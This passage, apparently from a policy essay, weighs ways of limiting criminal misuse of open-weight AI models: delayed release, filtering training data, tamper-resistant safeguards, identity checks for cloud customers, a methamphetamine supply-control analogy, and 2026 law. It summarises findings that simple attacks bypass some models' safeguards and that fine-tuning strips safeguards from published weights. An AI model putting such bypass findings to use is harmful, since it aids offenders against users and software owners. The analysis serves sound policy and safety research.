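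Anthropic gained a delay of about five months. It announced Mythos Preview in April, and *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system, without human help. In the paper's simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never got past those of the Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI had also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of earlier open models.

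During those five months, the organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. That is a benefit of waiting, but finding a flaw protects nobody until the owner fixes it and users install the fix.

### Filtering the training data

A developer that publishes its weights can leave dangerous material out of the training data. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but does not remove it. If the material was never in the training data, an offender has to teach the model the subject from the beginning.

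In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove text that could help someone make a biological weapon. They then tried to restore this knowledge by training the filtered models on 300 million tokens of relevant text, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after the initial training, and the paper reports no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

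But the filtered models could still use the missing information when a tester supplied it with the question, as a search tool would. The models were also far smaller than the leading open ones, and a larger model may work out some of what the filter removed. Anthropic's Mythos 5 outperformed specialised biology models at one step in designing the harmless viruses that carry gene therapies, though Anthropic had not trained it for that step. If general reasoning can replace specialised training, filters will become less effective as models improve.

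Filtering training data works better against biological misuse than against most of the crimes that police deal with. A developer can remove the small amount of specialised biology from the data without making the model worse at ordinary work. Hacking knowledge is much harder to filter out, since a programmer who finds and fixes flaws needs the same knowledge as an intruder. Fraud is harder still, because a convincing phishing email reads like an ordinary business email.

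In November 2022 the company Stability AI released the image model Stable Diffusion 2.0 after removing most sexual images from its training data. Many users disliked the results and stayed with version 1.5, and Stability AI loosened the filter within weeks. Filtering the new model's training data could not affect copies of version 1.5, which nudify tools kept using.

Filtering can also remove material that is illegal in itself. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of image links that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. The collection's owners published a cleaned version the next year. Models trained on the old version remain in circulation, but developers have no good reason to skip filtering.

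### Safeguards that resist tampering

People who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training models so that later changes either fail to restore the harmful behaviour or make the model useless.

The results have been disappointing. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their method withstood thousands of steps of further training. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that small changes to the test could make such defences fail, so published results could easily give a false sense of security. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most existing methods lasted no more than a few dozen steps. A 2026 paper by Kuo, Yadav and Smith is titled *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

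Making a published model tamper-resistant is much harder than protecting a hosted one. Anthropic could watch for attempts to get round Fable's safeguards and respond to each. A published file has to withstand every method anyone invents later, and offenders can try as often as they like without being seen. Partial tamper resistance would still hinder unskilled offenders, but only until a skilled one shared an altered copy.

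Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, its researchers assumed that the safeguards would fail, trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and tested it. This version did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. OpenAI also found that the model might be slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

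This test makes sense for a single release, but if every developer compares its model with the open models that already exist, each can add a small amount of danger and call it marginal, and after ten releases the total may be large. A fixed limit avoids this problem, although developers would have to agree on one.

### Identity checks for rented computers

The largest models need hardware so expensive that many offenders would have to rent it, so cloud companies may be a chokepoint. They could verify customers' identities, much as banks do, and refuse or report suspicious customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for hacking. The reporting duty rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later.

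A rule aimed at cloud companies' big customers would catch people who train models but miss most of those who misuse them, because misuse can cost too little to stand out among a cloud company's bills. In AISI's tests, a full run of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Epoch AI found that, for about $1,000, GLM-5.3 could turn a published Firefox fix into a working exploit before users had received the update.

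An offender pays an inference provider for a few minutes on an expensive machine instead of renting it. The bill is small because thousands of customers can share the machine. Checks would therefore have to cover every customer of every inference provider, including small providers, which would burden many honest people.

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much such checks would reduce crime, but the ways around them are familiar. Offenders could use stolen or resold accounts, models that owners have left open to the internet, or a provider in a country without checks, or they could run a smaller model at home.

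Identity checks may help investigators more than they help prevent crime. A provider that knows its customers can answer a court order with a name and a payment record, but police rarely get either when an offender uses an open model. Even a false name can give investigators a lead if the offender used it more than once.

### The methamphetamine precedent

Governments can act against illegal drugs by cutting off an ingredient instead of chasing sellers, as the United States did with methamphetamine. In the early 1990s, most American methamphetamine was made from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold and asthma medicines. In May 1995 the authorities shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the ingredients used to make the drug nationwide. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) measured the effects in *The War on Drugs*.

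| Measure | Change after the shutdown | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price per gram | $30 → $100 | original level within 4 months |
| Purity | 90% → 20% | near its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | −50% | near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | −35% | near their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | −50% | near their earlier level within 18 months |

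Methamphetamine use among people arrested for any offence fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

If hospital admissions recovered in a straight line over the 18 months, the shutdown prevented about four and a half months' worth, including a third of the first year's total. By the same kind of calculation, the booter seizures of December 2022 prevented at most 4.6% of a year's attacks. The action on ingredients was far more effective because two companies controlled so much of the supply, but its effect was temporary because producers found other sources.

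Later controls led to a similar substitution. A 2014 study by Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg found that state restrictions on sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine cut the number of small domestic methamphetamine laboratories by about a third. There was little sign that people used less of the drug, probably because imports replaced the lost production.

Making methamphetamine uses up ingredients such as ephedrine, so a producer whose supplier has closed soon has to stop or find another. Running an AI model uses electricity and computer time but leaves the model file intact. If every developer stopped publishing models tomorrow, everyone with a copy could keep using it, and the fall in hospital admissions would have no equivalent.

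Cutting off new model releases would gradually reduce the advantage that hackers and fraudsters get from AI. Software makers fix flaws, banks change their checks and spam filters are updated to recognise new messages, so old models become less useful to these offenders, who need newer ones to keep up. Someone making sexual images of a classmate faces no such defences and can still use a model from 2022.

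Hosted access is much closer to the drug case because the customer has to come back for every answer, so cancelling a stolen key hurts a reseller at once.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union is the only one of the three largest AI jurisdictions with binding duties written specifically for general-purpose models, and it exempts open models from some of them. Under the AI Act, a developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare the usual technical documentation, but it must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, whether or not they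 publish the weights.

Before the European Commission published its final guidelines in July 2025, De Gregorio (2025) warned in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that the exemption was ambiguous. If "open source" required a developer to publish its training data, hardly any open-weight model would qualify, and a looser reading could let dangerous models escape scrutiny. The guidelines focus on the licence and the published weights. A developer can keep its training data private, but a model whose licence forbids commercial use does not qualify.

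The size threshold has missed leading open models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, published in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations, a little over half the threshold. Its estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b are lower, while its estimate for OpenAI's hosted GPT-5 is roughly 6.6 × 10^25. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities, and newer open models may have exceeded the threshold.

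Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, and it can ask them to withdraw or recall a model. A recall achieves little once the model file is public. The same is true of the duties to guard weights against theft and to monitor a model after release, which De Gregorio criticises. The Act also applies to foreign developers that make their models available in Europe, for example on Hugging Face.

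In the United States, an executive order of 2 June 2026 told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. It also told them to develop a classified test of hacking ability and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the resulting framework covers certain hosted models and, so far, no open ones. The review therefore does not yet cover the models that developers cannot restrict after release.

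According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open-weight models in the summer and decided against one. In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said sanctions on Chinese AI companies were an option, but the complaint was the theft of American technology, not criminal misuse of the models. Uren cites an Axios source close to the administration who said that the leading AI companies or their allies lobbied for a ban every three to five months.

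China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in China, which may need a security assessment and registration. The rules do not directly govern publishing model files for foreign users. The government has promoted AI as a global public good, and Chinese companies have published model weights partly to win acceptance abroad. In July 2026, Beijing was reportedly considering export limits on AI technology, including open models. Uren expected the government to stop tolerating powerful models whose safeguards are easy to remove.

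Four months later Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro. The companies themselves show signs of caution, though. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai was holding back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. Judging by the later results of Anthropic's researchers, that work did not make the safeguards much stronger.

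### Whether restriction is worth attempting

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He argues that governments should improve the security of public and private systems to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk. He points out that the hacker in the Lawfare case broke into at least 14 companies with models that were no longer the best available. He says the same hacker could now automate his attacks just as well with an open model on his own computer.

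That argument is strong for routine hacking, where open models are already good enough, but weaker for abilities they do not yet have. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI in July, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Restriction can no longer keep offenders from the abilities open models already have, but it still delays their access to the more advanced ones by some months.

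Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, wants developers to stop publishing models with dangerous abilities. He told The Next Web that attackers adapt faster than defenders, giving the example of a ransomware crew that can change its tactics in a week when a hospital cannot. De Gregorio would restrict specific dangerous abilities, such as reliably writing exploits for serious flaws, and leave the rest of the model open, though he accepts that this is technically difficult. Such restrictions would be easier if filtering worked as well for hacking as it did in the biology experiment, but so far there is little reason to expect that.

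Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that an open system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. His company's experience in July supports his claim, since its staff could use an open model when the hosted ones had blocked them. Papadatos calls the claim overstated. One successful defence shows that open models can be useful in an emergency, but it is weak evidence that they help defenders more than attackers overall.

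Open models have benefits outside security too. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants on a phone with no signal. AISI lists privacy, low cost and protection against a provider changing or withdrawing the model. Its own safety researchers need access to weights for some of their work. A limit that applied only to the most dangerous new models would affect almost none of these benefits, because uses like diagnosing cassava don't require a model that can write exploits.

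The benefit to offenders is harder to see. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop, partly because the companies behind the models do not report criminal use. He cites TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company that saw Chinese state-linked hackers more than double their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for some of their work. The hackers may have been expanding anyway, but they evidently found the models useful.

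Much of this dispute depends on how quickly defenders can act. People who favour a release limit need defenders to use the extra months it provides, while people who favour defence need them to keep up without that time. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment is a problem for both groups. If an attacker can build an exploit from a fix before users receive the update, even a software maker that promptly finds and repairs its flaws has to deliver the repairs much faster than it does now.

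Neither position fits sexual images well. Someone whose classmate has made a fake nude picture of them has no equivalent of the update a hospital can install. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released too early to be affected by any limit now under discussion, but the growth in fakes after Wan's release suggests that newer models still make the problem worse. A limit on release could still affect the next such model if its developer tested for this kind of abuse before publishing it, but the tests governments are now building to identify dangerous models focus on hacking and weapons.
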